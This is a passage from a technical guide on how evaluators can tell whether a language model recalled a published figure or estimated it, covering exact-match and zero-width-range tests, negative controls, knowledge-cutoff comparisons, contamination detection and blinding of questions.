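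In financial questions, the background text can supply the numbers needed to calculate the answer. If a question mentions that Apple's revenue grew 7.8% from $365.8 billion in 2021, the model can calculate $394.3 billion without recalling it. *QuantSightBench* filters out questions that a model could answer by simple calculation from the context, and an exact-match test needs the same filter.

A model can also recall the parts of a total and add them up, such as Apple's revenue from iPhones, services and its other categories. Rounded to one decimal place, the five categories in Apple's accounts add up to exactly $394.3 billion, so even an exact match could be a sum. Asking for each part in a separate call shows whether the model could have done this. If it gives the exact total but gets the parts wrong, it probably didn't add them up.

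### Shortcuts that happen to be right

Saynova and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts South Korean citizenship for someone called Kye Ji-Su because the name looks Korean. If 80% of the people with Korean names in a question set are South Korean citizens, this shortcut gives the right answer for them without recalling anything about them. It is always wrong for the other 20%, so they are the people worth asking about, since only a model that recalls something about them can answer correctly.

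The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. A model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because London often follows "was born in", whoever the person is. Getting the same answer to several rewordings doesn't rule out this kind of shortcut. GPT-2 XL included Canadian citizenship among its top three predictions for an invented person, Balo Windhair, in response to five different wordings of the prompt.

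A model could also use a name to guess a number, such as answering "seven to seven" when asked how many member countries the Group of Seven has. The Group of 77 has 134 members, so a model that relies on the name will get it wrong. A question set should include such misleading names. Saynova and colleagues found signs of name-based shortcuts for things other than people, but their filters could not detect these shortcuts.

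### Ranges that are too narrow on every question

Some models give narrow ranges whether or not they can recall the answer. FermiEval, the benchmark in *LLMs are Overconfident*, uses questions from the Science Olympiad, a US school competition. Answers are needed only to the nearest power of ten, such as the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The models' 99% ranges contained the true answer only 65% of the time on average, and changing the requested confidence level made little difference. For example, GPT-4o mini's ranges contained it 63% of the time at a requested 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

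The paper explains the plateau with a "perception tunnel". Suppose a model has inferred a full distribution of possible answers, but each call uses only a slice of it as if it were the whole. The slice holds a share β of the probability, and its position varies randomly between calls. A range meant to contain 90% of the probability then contains 90% of β. With β = 0.65, the ranges would contain the true answer about 59%, 62% and 64% of the time at the three confidence levels, close to GPT-4o mini's results. However, the paper presents the tunnel as an assumption, and other kinds of overconfidence could produce a similar pattern.

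A tunnel of this size is not enough to produce zero-width ranges for precise figures. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, a β of 0.65 shrinks the 95% range from 3.9 × s to between 1.7 × s and 2.5 × s, depending on where the slice falls. The range would fit inside the last published digit of Apple's revenue only if s were below about $60 million, and a 5% error is about $20 billion. For an unemployment rate given to the nearest whole percent, an s of half a percentage point could be small enough. Ordinary overconfidence is therefore a serious problem for coarse questions, but it is unlikely to explain a zero-width range on a four-digit figure.

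The paper corrects the ranges with conformal prediction, a method that uses questions with known answers to work out how much wider the ranges need to be. For each of these questions, it calculates how far the true value y lies outside the range from L to U:

score = max(L − y, y − U)

The score is negative if the range contains the true value. With 500 calibration questions and a 99% target, the method takes the 496th smallest score and extends both ends of every new range by that amount. This brought the share of ranges containing the true value to about 99%.

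This correction is useful for anyone who wants reliable ranges, but it makes the zero-width-range test unusable. It adds the same margin to a recalled value as to a guess, so no range has zero width afterward. The evaluator should count zero-width ranges before making any such correction.

Another correction in the paper suits the test better. For a 95% range, the evaluator asks for the range many times, then takes the 2.5% quantile of the lower ends and the 97.5% quantile of the upper ends. The paper proves that, if the tunnel assumption holds, this combined range approaches the correct one as the number of calls grows. A firmly recalled value would keep a zero-width range because both ends would be the same on every call, while the range around an estimate would widen. The paper's experiments do not test this method, which would fail for a model that repeats the same narrow guess every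 time.

*QuantSightBench* shows that models' ranges are too narrow when they have to forecast. Its 1,000 questions concern quantities reported between September 2025 and January 2026, and it includes only models with a documented cutoff before that period. When models had a news search tool, their 90% ranges contained the true value between 61.5% (DeepSeek v3.2) and 79.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the time. For values between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained the true value more than 80% of the time, but for values above 100,000, most fell below 65%.

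All the models gave relatively wider ranges where their errors were larger, though some adjusted much more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranges were fairly wide but still contained the correct answer only 68% of the time.

An evaluator should check each of these questions before using it as a negative control. At least two of the three examples printed in the paper had answers that were public before September 2025. One is about how much climate finance developed countries agreed to provide each year by 2035, which governments had settled at $300 billion in November 2024. Another is about the confirmed deaths in the Air India crash of June 2025, which news reports put at 260 by July. A zero-width range on either question could be justified.

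Newer models still have this problem. *CausalDS* (2026) asked models to estimate causal effects from data and give 95% ranges. GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained the true effect only 46% of the time, and every model tested did worst on this kind of calibration.

An evaluator can test whether a model's zero-width ranges are informative by checking how often they are correct. If a model gives 100 zero-width ranges at 95% confidence and only 40 contain the published value, it is far too confident. It may still have recalled some of those 40 values, but the zero width alone doesn't show which ones.

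### Prompts that push the model towards one number

The FermiEval prompt requires both ends of the range to be whole powers of ten, and tells the model to use the same power for both if that power holds enough of the probability. This rule is reasonable for rough estimates, but it lets a model give a zero-width range without knowing the exact number. The answer "10¹³ to 10¹³" means only that 10¹³ is the nearest power of ten, which is true of any number from about 3 trillion to 32 trillion. If the model's estimate is near the middle of that interval on a logarithmic scale, it can be 95% sure of the power even when its estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.8.

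Software can also round a range to zero width without the evaluator noticing. If a model gives a range of 4.1% to 4.4% for unemployment but the program stores only whole numbers, the recorded range is 4 to 4. Asking for revenue "in whole billions" has a similar effect, since $393.8 billion to $394.4 billion becomes $394 billion to $394 billion. Evaluators can find these cases easily by saving the original replies, and can prevent them by allowing more decimal places than the published value has.

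Asking a model for a single number hides doubt it would otherwise express. When *QuantSightBench* asked GPT-5.1 to forecast Montreal's population in 2027, without asking for a range, the model gave about 4.76 million and added a plausible range of 4.52 to 4.96 million. If the model had been told to return only a number, the evaluator would have seen just "4.76 million", which looks much more certain.

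Asking a model to assess an answer it has just given can also inflate its confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models state their confidence in each of four options, only one of which could be correct, so the four figures should add up to 100%. When each option appeared as the model's own answer, the totals averaged 198% to 315%, depending on how the study measured confidence, compared with 135% to 243% when it appeared as the user's answer. These were multiple-choice questions, but the result is another reason to ask for the range in a fresh call.

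If rewording the prompt or changing the output format sharply changes the zero-width rate but hardly affects the exact-match rate, the format is probably responsible. The better format is the one that gives fewer zero-width ranges on the negative controls while still giving them on the positive controls.

### When both tests give the same false alarm

One cause can produce both an exact match and a zero-width range on the same question, so they may not be separate pieces of evidence. Suppose again that the model recalled 30% of the values. Recalled values always match and get zero-width ranges 80% of the time. For the other values, the answer matches by luck 2% of the time and, independently, the range has zero width 8% of the time. An exact match alone gives a 96% probability of recall, and adding a zero-width range raises it to 99.5%.

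Now suppose the model can compute 5% of the values it did not recall, and always gives them exactly and with a zero-width range. An exact match then implies an 86% probability of recall. Adding a zero-width range raises this only to 87%, because nearly all the unrecalled answers that match exactly were computed, and those also have zero-width ranges. An evaluator who treated the two results as independent would estimate about 98%.

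Easy guesses, shortcuts and coarse output formats can also produce an exact match and a zero-width range together without recall. A general habit of giving narrow ranges is less of a problem, because it doesn't help the model match a four-digit figure. The evaluator can count how often both signs appear together on the negative controls, and use that joint rate instead of multiplying the separate rates. This works only if the controls include as many guessable and computable questions as the real set. Bare questions about invented companies don't meet that condition.

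## When recall leaves no exact match and no zero-width range

Both tests can also miss recall. A model that retrieves an imprecise or outdated value gives a wrong answer, and one that retrieves the right value may still put a range around it. In both cases, the model appears to be estimating. The evaluator's question may also fail to elicit a value the model has stored.

### Blurred memories of economic data

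In their Federal Reserve study, Crane and colleagues tested how accurately Claude 3.5 Sonnet could give quarterly values for four US economic series back to the 1940s. They prompted it to reason step by step, use everything it knew and give a single number. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error for the 2010s, comparing the average of ten answers with the fully revised figures. The last column roughly estimates how often answers would match to one decimal place if their errors were normally distributed and of that size.

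| Series | Typical error, in percentage points | Expected match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.07 | 52% |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.15 | 26% |
| GDP growth | 1.07 | 4% |
| Industrial production growth | 2.60 | 2% |

An exact-match test would find almost no recall of GDP growth. But the model tracked recessions and recoveries well and mainly missed quarter-to-quarter swings. It may have retrieved blurred versions of the quarterly figures, or it may have known when the recessions happened and estimated growth from that. Crane and colleagues call both "recall".

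Comparing the size of a model's errors before and after its knowledge cutoff can help to distinguish recall from reasoning. In the S&P 500 test by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, GPT-4o's errors were nearly 30 times as large after the cutoff as before it. A gap that large shows recall even if no answer is exactly right. The comparison is less useful for unemployment, which changes slowly enough that a model can estimate it fairly well for some time after its cutoff.

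An evaluator can also count near misses, such as answers within 1% of the published value. Estimation without recall produces near misses much more often than exact matches. An estimator with a 5% error lands within 1% of the value about 16% of the time, and one with a 2% error does so about 38% of the time. The near-miss rate is therefore evidence of approximate recall only if it clearly exceeds the rate on a well-matched negative control.

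A model can also recall dates imprecisely. Crane and colleagues told the model to imagine that it was 5pm on a given day, and asked for the latest month for which data were available. They asked this ten times for each of 13 economic indicators, for each day in the 60 weeks starting on January 1, 2014. The model often recalled the release dates correctly but was sometimes off by a few days. For any single indicator, fewer than 7% of days had a majority of answers that cited unreleased data. But those days differed between indicators, so 20.2% of days had such a majority for at least one indicator.

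One of these mistakes looks more like reasoning than blurred memory. The US jobs report usually comes out on the first Friday of the month, but the December 2014 report came out on the second Friday, January 9, 2015. In early January the model was already confident that the report was out, probably because it had applied the usual schedule. Exceptions like this are useful test questions because a model that works from a rule gets them wrong.

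### Blends of several stored values

Approximate recall may come from mixing several values from the model's training data. Crane and colleagues estimated how much each version of the GDP figures contributed to the model's answers for 1980 to 2019. When the prompt asked for the revised figure, the best-fitting weighted average was 59% revised figure and 41% first release. When it asked for the first release, the average was 66% first release and 34% revised figure.

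Suppose statisticians first put growth at 2.0% and later revised it to 3.0%. With these weights, the model would answer about 2.6% when asked for the revised figure and 2.3% when asked for the first release. Neither answer equals either published figure, so checking for an exact match with both would not reveal the recall.

However, the weights don't prove that the model blends values, because they describe averages of ten answers. A model that answers 2.0% four times and 3.0% six times also averages 2.6%, although every answer is an exact recall. The evaluator should therefore look at the separate answers. Two clusters at the published values mean that the model switches between versions, while a single cluster between them fits either a blend or an estimate. Both versions measure the same growth imperfectly, so any good estimate will be correlated with both.

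The model may also mix data from neighbouring quarters. Crane and colleagues told it to ignore all later data, then checked whether its errors for one quarter correlated with surprises in the next. They defined a surprise as the gap between actual growth and the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists. A simple comparison showed no link. They then adjusted for the forecast and for growth in the current and two previous quarters. For 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, a positive surprise of one percentage point went with an answer 0.16 points higher for the quarter before. For 1960 to 1989 the figure was 0.27 points, but there was no clear link over the whole period. Crane and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, which seems right because the result depends so much on the adjustments and the period.

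### Past events with the wrong details

Bhaskara and colleagues looked for imprecise memories of events. They collected 1,300 yes-or-no prediction markets that closed in 2023 and 2024, and asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about each one. The prompt told the models to use any genuine memory of the event and to list at least two details that would confirm it, such as a date or a final score. A model that didn't remember the event was supposed to say so.

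A recalled outcome scored 0 if it was wrong, 0.5 if it was right but came with clear factual errors, and 1 if the details were also correct. Checking the details matters because guesses at yes-or-no outcomes are often right. Each model received a score on roughly 70% of the events, and the scores averaged about 0.9.

That average makes the models' memories look more precise than they may be. The fact-checker, Claude Haiku 4.5 with web search, had instructions to ignore dates that were wrong by days and figures that were wrong by less than about 10%. A model that dated Anna Sawai's Emmy win a week late would therefore not have lost any points, though it would have failed an exact-match test on the date. The lenient score is the better measure of whether a model remembers facts in outline, but it needs a negative control because a 10% margin also accepts many estimates.

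The study's link between recall and forecasting also needs care. The outcomes of the open markets were still unknown, so Bhaskara and colleagues measured how far each forecast was from the market price. If the price π is the correct probability, a forecast p has an expected Brier score of

(p − π)² + π(1 − π)

so a forecast closer to the price really is better. If the price is wrong, a model can move closer to it and become less accurate. The result also depended on the measure. Better recall of similar past events went with a smaller squared distance from the price (p-value 0.008), but there was no clear link when the study used log loss, which penalises confident disagreement more heavily (p-value 0.38).

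### Older and rival values

A model can recall a published value correctly and still be marked wrong. If asked for the population of Austin, Texas, it might give the 2010 census count of 790,390 when the answer key has the 2020 count of 961,855.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found many such answers from base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been through instruction tuning. On 18 facts that change regularly, the models gave the current answer to 4% of prompts and a real but older answer to 81%. One possible reason is that a base model has only a vague idea of what year it is. When van Adrichem and colleagues had OLMo 2 7B complete prompts about the current year, its answers averaged 2016, although its training data ran to December 2023. After instruction tuning, it gave 2023 every time. A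 question about the "current" population leaves the model to choose the year, and different models may choose differently.

The newer value is often stored as well. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight base models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of government or chief executive. It kept the changes for which a model could produce the newer name when the question included a date. In 4% to 10% of these, depending on the model, the older name was more probable than the newer one when the question had no date, but less probable when it had one.

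In these cases of conflict, starting the prompt with a date recovered the newer name 61–81% of the time. That doesn't show how often a date would help in general, since Hossain and colleagues chose the cases partly because a dated question favoured the newer name. They also copied the model's internal state at a single layer from the dated question into the undated one, which switched the answer in 72–85% of cases at the most effective layer. The model already had the newer name, but the undated question favoured the older one. The experiment used names and fairly small models, so the rates may not apply to numbers or to larger models.

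The evaluator should put a date in every question, score the answers against every published value, and report matches to the current value separately from matches to older ones. If adding a date changes the answer from 790,390 to 961,855, the model has recalled both counts.

Accepting more values raises the coincidence floor. The effect is tiny for Austin, because an estimator is very unlikely to hit either of two six-digit counts, but it can be large for GDP growth. An estimator with a typical error of one percentage point matches a single figure to one decimal place about 4% of the time. *Forecasting in the Fog* found that GDP figures had been revised about ten times on average. If all the versions were different and close together, about 40% of the same estimator's answers would match one of them. The negative controls therefore need as many acceptable values as the real questions, with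 similar gaps between them.

### A range around a stored value

A model may retrieve $394.3 billion and still answer "$384.3 billion to $404.3 billion" because the prompt asked for a range. The zero-width-range test misses this recall, but the midpoint of the range is exactly the published figure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 overstated its uncertainty about solubilities it had recalled, which suggests that such hedging may be common.

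To look for hedged recall, the evaluator takes the ranges that don't have zero width and counts how often the midpoint equals the published value at the stated precision. The same count on the negative controls gives the floor. Suppose 24 of 150 midpoints match on the real questions (16%) and 2 of 100 match on the controls (2%). Using the same correction as for exact matches, the share of these ranges built around a recalled value is

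(0.16 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) ≈ 14%.

The 95% Wilson intervals are 11% to 23% for the real questions and 0.6% to 7% for the controls. They don't overlap, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

Rounding can hide the stored value. If a model widens $394.3 billion to "$380 billion to $410 billion", the midpoint is $395 billion, which doesn't match. The prompt should therefore ask for both ends to at least as many decimal places as the published figure. A model may also create the range by dividing and multiplying by the same factor instead of subtracting and adding the same amount. With a factor of 1.1, the range is $358.5 billion to $433.7 billion, and its midpoint is $396.1 billion. The square root of the product of the two ends recovers $394.3 billion. An evaluator who tries both kinds of midpoint must also try both on the controls.

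Asking for a median along with the two ends of the range avoids most of these problems. The model can give the exact figure as the median even if it rounds the ends, and the evaluator compares the median with the published value.

A midpoint is evidence of recall only if it matches the published value, not merely the model's own answer. In an example from Crane and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked for the first published figure for GDP growth in the last quarter of 1945. The model reasoned that the economy was moving from wartime to peacetime production, arrived at a range of −2% to −5%, and answered −3.5%, exactly halfway between. Their data contain no first-release figure for that quarter, and the model had evidently turned a rough range into a single number.

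If the evaluator can see the model's token probabilities, these may also show a stored value that isn't apparent from the written range, as they did when Gao and colleagues asked about Kodak.

### Facts that a model has stored but fails to retrieve

Calderon and colleagues tested models on Wikipedia facts and found that the strongest had encoded nearly all of the facts but still failed to recall 11–12% of them, even with thinking. The failures were concentrated on obscure facts and reversed questions.

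Popular and obscure facts differed mainly in how easily the model could retrieve them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Among the encoded facts, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones. A low match rate for small companies may therefore mean that the model has stored their figures but can't easily retrieve them.

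This explanation is less likely for a small model. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts a model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

A reversed question gives what came later in the original text and asks for what came first. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of the encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier, so the models could recognise answers they failed to produce. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons, so trying more synonyms is probably a poor way to find stored facts.

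These results suggest two follow-up tests for figures that a model fails to match. One is a multiple-choice recognition test, which can show that a value is stored, even though multiple choice is a poor format for an exact-match test. The wrong options have to be close to the published value, such as $391.8 billion and $396.7 billion for Apple, so that a rough estimate can't pick out the right one. The evaluator then compares the model's score with its score on similar questions about figures published after the cutoff.

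The other test is to give the model the text that originally led up to the fact, as Calderon and colleagues did to check whether a model had encoded it. They used passages of about 100 words and turned thinking off so that the model couldn't work out the answer in writing. An evaluator can do the same with an old encyclopedia article or company report, cut off just before the figure. The passage must not contain numbers that would let the model calculate the answer. Passages published after the model's training cutoff can provide the floor.

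### Why a long chain of thought doesn't rule out recall

A long chain of thought, the text a model writes while thinking, does not prove that the model reasoned its way to an answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking also helps models recall facts that need no intermediate steps. One of their question sets, SimpleQA Verified, has 1,000 short factual questions, 90% of which ask for a single fact. If thinking helped by breaking questions into steps, it should have helped more on the other 10%, which are more complex. They found no sign of this, although there were too few complex questions to rule out a modest difference.

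The chains of thought rarely contained a derivation. They mostly listed related facts or possible answers, or described plans for a web search that the model could not run. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to name the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, but succeeded after listing the kings in order. It also succeeded with reasoning off when Gekhman and colleagues gave it the facts from that list without the answer.

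Even irrelevant text can help the model recall a fact. When asked what year the engineer Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the same model answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with it on. Its chain of thought only restated the question and planned a search. Replacing that text with "Let me think." repeated to a similar length also produced the correct year, but a single "Let me think." didn't. An exact-match test with reasoning off would have recorded a near miss, suggesting that the model had estimated the year.

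On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of repeated filler increased with its length up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined. Ma and Hewitt (2026) argue in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that the right reasoning for recall is whatever brings out the memory, even if it isn't deductive or doesn't make sense to a person. They also found that reasoning models don't produce their best reasoning for recall by default. An evaluator looking for stored values should therefore also try telling the model to think step by step, even if it already reasons before answering.

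An error in a chain of thought can keep a model from recalling a value it has stored. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash listed while answering questions from SimpleQA Verified. Its final answers were correct 41.4% of the time when all the listed facts were true, but 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of the gap probably arises because harder questions produce more false facts, but a smaller difference remained when they compared answers to the same question.

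A long chain of thought is therefore not evidence that a model reasoned instead of recalling. *Molecular Déjà Vu* also found that higher reasoning effort led to more flags for recall, which is consistent with this. The content of the text is more informative than its length. If a model lists facts about Apple and then gives $394.3 billion, but that number can't be derived from those facts, the model more likely recalled it.

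### Training on an answer without learning to repeat it

Repeating a question can reveal a stored value when the stated range doesn't, but only if the model repeats its answer. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, studied a test based on this idea, Contamination Detection via output Distribution (CDD), which is meant to detect contamination (test questions in a model's training data).

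CDD takes one answer at temperature zero as a reference, then samples 50 more at temperature 0.8. The score is the share of samples that differ from the reference by no more than 5% of the length. For a 100-token solution, a sample can differ by up to five token edits and still count as a match. For a revenue figure of about six tokens, 5% is less than one edit, so the score is the share of identical answers.

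Sela further trained three small open models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, on problems and solutions from school maths, competition maths and programming. The training data included some of the test problems once, five times or ten times, so Sela knew which ones each model had seen. Sela then tested how well CDD could distinguish these from unseen problems, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

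For the largest model, after three passes through the data, CDD exceeded 55% accuracy in only 7 of 27 conditions, while perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, did so in 26. When the training data included each test problem once, CDD was right only 50–53% of the time. Its accuracy depended on how much the training could change the model. On school maths problems included ten times, CDD scored 51% when the number of parameters adjusted in training equalled about 0.2% of the model's total, 92% at about 6%, and 96% when training adjusted all the model's parameters.

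In one problem, Martha loses half of her 18 crayons and buys 20 more, so the correct answer is 29. The lightest training included this answer ten times in each pass, but the model then answered 42 at temperature zero and 38 in a sample. After full training, it reproduced the original solution both times.

In the first case, the model didn't retrieve the answer, so a recall test had nothing to detect. Perplexity could still detect contamination because Sela applied it to the problem's wording, which had become familiar to the model. Varied answers therefore don't rule out that a question was in the training data, since a model may be familiar with the question without being able to recall its answer.

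Sela warns against applying these results to larger models, and CDD worked better in its original tests, which used models with about 7 billion parameters. A single figure is also easier to repeat than a whole worked solution. But checking for repeated answers can still miss recall in a large model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, gave three identical predictions for only 38% of the recalled molecules.

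## Checking a verdict by taking away what the model could look up

When the exact-match and zero-width-range tests are inconclusive, an evaluator can remove the model's access to stored answers and measure how much its accuracy drops. A model that was recalling should lose most of its exact matches, while one that was reasoning should do about as well as before. To remove that access, the evaluator can ask about dates after the knowledge cutoff, disguise the question, or replace real entities with invented ones. The evaluator can also compare the model's accuracy on values that appear in the training text with its accuracy on values that don't.

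### Questions before and after the cutoff

For the cutoff comparison, the evaluator asks the same kind of question about dates before and after the cutoff, such as the quarterly revenue of 50 companies over three years, and calculates the match rate for each quarter. If the rate stays high until the cutoff and then drops to the level expected by coincidence, that suggests recall. A similar rate before and after suggests estimation, if there are enough later questions to detect a difference.

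The comparison works only if the cutoff date is right, and the vendor's stated date may be wrong. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of AI trading agents, reports that for 2026 models, actual cutoffs were three to six months earlier than vendors stated, and for some 2025 models, up to eight months earlier. The figures come from *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026), a test of how much models know about events after a given date.

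Jia gave each model only a month between January 2005 and June 2026 and asked it, usually 20 times, which way the market had moved. The measured cutoff is the last month for which the model recalled an outcome in more than 10% of its answers. Three small models never stopped answering, but their accuracy was about the same as chance, so Jia gave them no cutoff. Seven of the 12 models with a measured cutoff had an official date to compare it with.

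| Model | Vendor's date | Measured cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | October 2025 | 3 months earlier |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 | 6 months earlier |
| GPT-5.4-mini | August 2025 | September 2025 | 1 month later |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | October 2024 | 4 months earlier |
| Gemini 2.5 (two models) | January 2025 | May–June 2024 | 7–8 months earlier |
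| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | none |

The survey's "three to six months" therefore seems to rest on two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, which are too few to justify subtracting a few months from every vendor's date.

*FinCutBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial knowledge, puts Claude Haiku 4.5's cutoff in February 2025, four months later than Jia's date. February 2025 matches the date Anthropic gives for the model's reliable knowledge, though Anthropic dates the end of the training data to July 2025. The gap between stated and detected cutoffs can also be much larger than Jia found. *LLMLagBench* (2025) detected a cutoff of September 2023 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, although OpenAI states July 2024. When prompted for its cutoff, the model output September 2021.

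Part of the disagreement arises because the benchmarks test different kinds of knowledge. Llama 3.1 70B recalled market directions up to Meta's stated cutoff of December 2023. But *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* found that Llama 3.3 70B, with the same stated cutoff, chose the correct economic or financial value no more often than chance for dates after mid-2021, though it claimed to know such values for dates up to early 2023. A model can recall that 2022 was a bad year for shares without recalling each month's inflation rate. The evaluator should therefore measure the cutoff with the same kind of question as the real test uses.

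The cutoff also depends on the threshold. When Jia varied the threshold between 5% and 20%, the cutoff moved by no more than a month for nine of the 12 models, but by nine months for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

A model's actual cutoff may also be up to a few months later than the stated one, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), which treats the release date as a strict upper limit. To be safe, an evaluator can take the earlier questions from well before the measured cutoff and the later ones from after the release date.

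Using one cutoff date for several models can spoil the comparison. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* labelled events from June 30, 2025 onwards "post-cutoff" for all its Claude models. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a stated cutoff of January 2026, and about 480 of its 1,152 "post-cutoff" events had resolved by then. So the small difference between the two periods for that model is weak evidence that it wasn't recalling.

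Jia ran into the same problem when asking models to date economic data with the dates removed. One model seemed to succeed on 69% of the months after a fixed boundary, but nine of those 17 months fell before the model's own measured cutoff. It succeeded on only three of the eight months after that cutoff.

### When later questions are harder or easier

Accuracy may also fall after the cutoff because the later questions happen to be harder. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, checked for this with forecasting questions from Metaculus. They tested nine models on questions that resolved before all the models' cutoffs and on others that resolved after all of them. The models' average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Human forecasters on the site scored 0.232 and 0.243, counting only predictions from the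 first two weeks of each question. Subtracting the human change removes the part that difficulty explains:

(0.24 − 0.11) − (0.243 − 0.232) ≈ 0.12

Almost all of the models' loss remains, so harder questions are unlikely to be the cause.

Another way to hold difficulty constant is to give the same questions to two models with different cutoffs. On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.136, where lower is better. GPT-5.1's stated cutoff is September 2024, and Li and colleagues placed DeepSeek's around the end of that year. On questions after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so DeepSeek's advantage in that quarter probably came from memory. This inference depends on DeepSeek's cutoff, which the company doesn't publish. Based on the counts in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, its financial knowledge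 ends in the third quarter of 2024, the same as GPT-5's.

Easier questions can hide recall. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration error. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from events that didn't. Uncertainty depends only on how evenly the outcomes split between yes and no. For Claude Opus, resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034 on the later events, as we would expect if the model could no longer rely on memory. But uncertainty also fell, from 0.233 to 0.215, and calibration improved, so the overall score got better.

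Exact matches are less sensitive to difficulty than forecasting scores. In the earlier example of the value 437, the three-digit match rate fell from 43% to 2% only when the estimates became 25 times worse.

### Hiding the name, the scale and the structure

Blinding means disguising a question so that a stored answer is harder to look up. The evaluator repeats the question with more disguise each time. If the model was recalling the answer, its exact matches should disappear as the disguise increases.

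Busch and colleagues used six levels of blinding in their March 2026 study. They either named the property, called it only a "molecular property", or removed all mention of chemistry and called it a "sample property". In the last case, they also replaced every atom and symbol in the SMILES string with a different character, which preserves the pattern of branches and rings but makes the molecule unrecognisable.

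For each of these three descriptions, the team either kept the published values or turned them upside down and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100:

new value = 100 × (highest − value) / (highest − lowest)

If the boiling points in a set run from 0 °C to 200 °C, a compound that boils at 80 °C gets the value 60. The prompt includes examples so that the model can learn the new scale.

The team blinded their positive controls to find out how each level of blinding affects values a model has memorised. For the 45 boiling points, each prompt listed 30 compounds with their values and asked for the value of another. Nine models answered ten times per compound at each level. The table shows the three-digit match rate and the digit retention from the first digit to the second. Coincidence alone would give a retention of about 10%. The last two levels don't work for atomic weights, because each element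 appears only once and a model can't learn anything from the disguised symbols.

| Level | Description of the property | Values | Boiling points: match rate | Boiling points: retention | Atomic weights: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Named | Original | 61.1% | 87% | 100% |
| 2 | Named | Transformed | 10.2% | 52% | 77% |
| 3 | "Molecular property" | Original | 51.4% | 83% | 100% |
| 4 | "Molecular property" | Transformed | 2.1% | 27% | 31% |
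| 5 | "Sample property", disguised structure | Original | 0.4% | 18% | – |
| 6 | "Sample property", disguised structure | Transformed | 0.3% | 13% | – |

Hiding the name alone barely reduced retention on the boiling points, from 87% to 83%, presumably because a model that sees 30 familiar compounds next to their boiling points can tell what the numbers are. Retention fell much further for the smallest models, from 66% to 11% for GPT-5 nano and from 78% to 27% for GPT-4.1 nano.

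Transforming the values mainly stopped the weaker models. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 nano dropped to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro retained 74% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 79%. GPT-5 fell from 92% to 31%, so strength wasn't the only factor. A model can undo the transformation if it remembers the boiling points of two of the examples. In the set that runs from 0 °C to 200 °C, water appears as 50 and a compound that boils at 60 °C appears as 70, and the straight line through those two points converts every other value.

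Low retention on transformed values may also understate recall. A model that retrieves the right boiling point but converts it incorrectly won't match, so it looks as if it had recalled nothing.

When the structure was also disguised, retention fell to about the floor. The 95% intervals were 10% to 27% at level 5 and 7% to 20% at level 6. A test of 45 compounds is too small to rule out that the model still recalled a few values.

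Blinding also removes knowledge that a model may legitimately reason from. Between levels 1 and 6, the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions and the true values fell from 0.72 to 0.35 on lipophilicity, but only from 0.96 to 0.92 on solubility. The larger drop more likely reflects the loss of knowledge about how structure affects lipophilicity than contamination or shallow shortcuts, the explanation Busch and colleagues suggest for such a collapse. Their own digit test had found no recall of the lipophilicity values.

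Blinding can raise accuracy. On the QM7 energies, Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation rose from about 0.06 at level 1 to 0.44 at level 6, probably because blinding kept the model from applying mistaken ideas about the property. A change in overall accuracy under blinding is therefore poor evidence for or against recall. The loss of exact matches is better evidence, because general knowledge of chemistry is rarely enough to get the third digit right.

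It is hard to hide which company a question is about, since models can often work it out from small clues. An evaluator should at least hide the clues one at a time. Jia did this with monthly economic data, measuring how much more pessimistic a model's forecasts were for crisis months than for calm ones. For GPT-5.4-mini, removing the date and all other clues to it shrank this gap by 33.8 percentage points. The date itself accounted for 14.4 of those points and the surrounding context for 19.4. Someone who compared only the full and fully masked versions might have attributed the whole change to the date.

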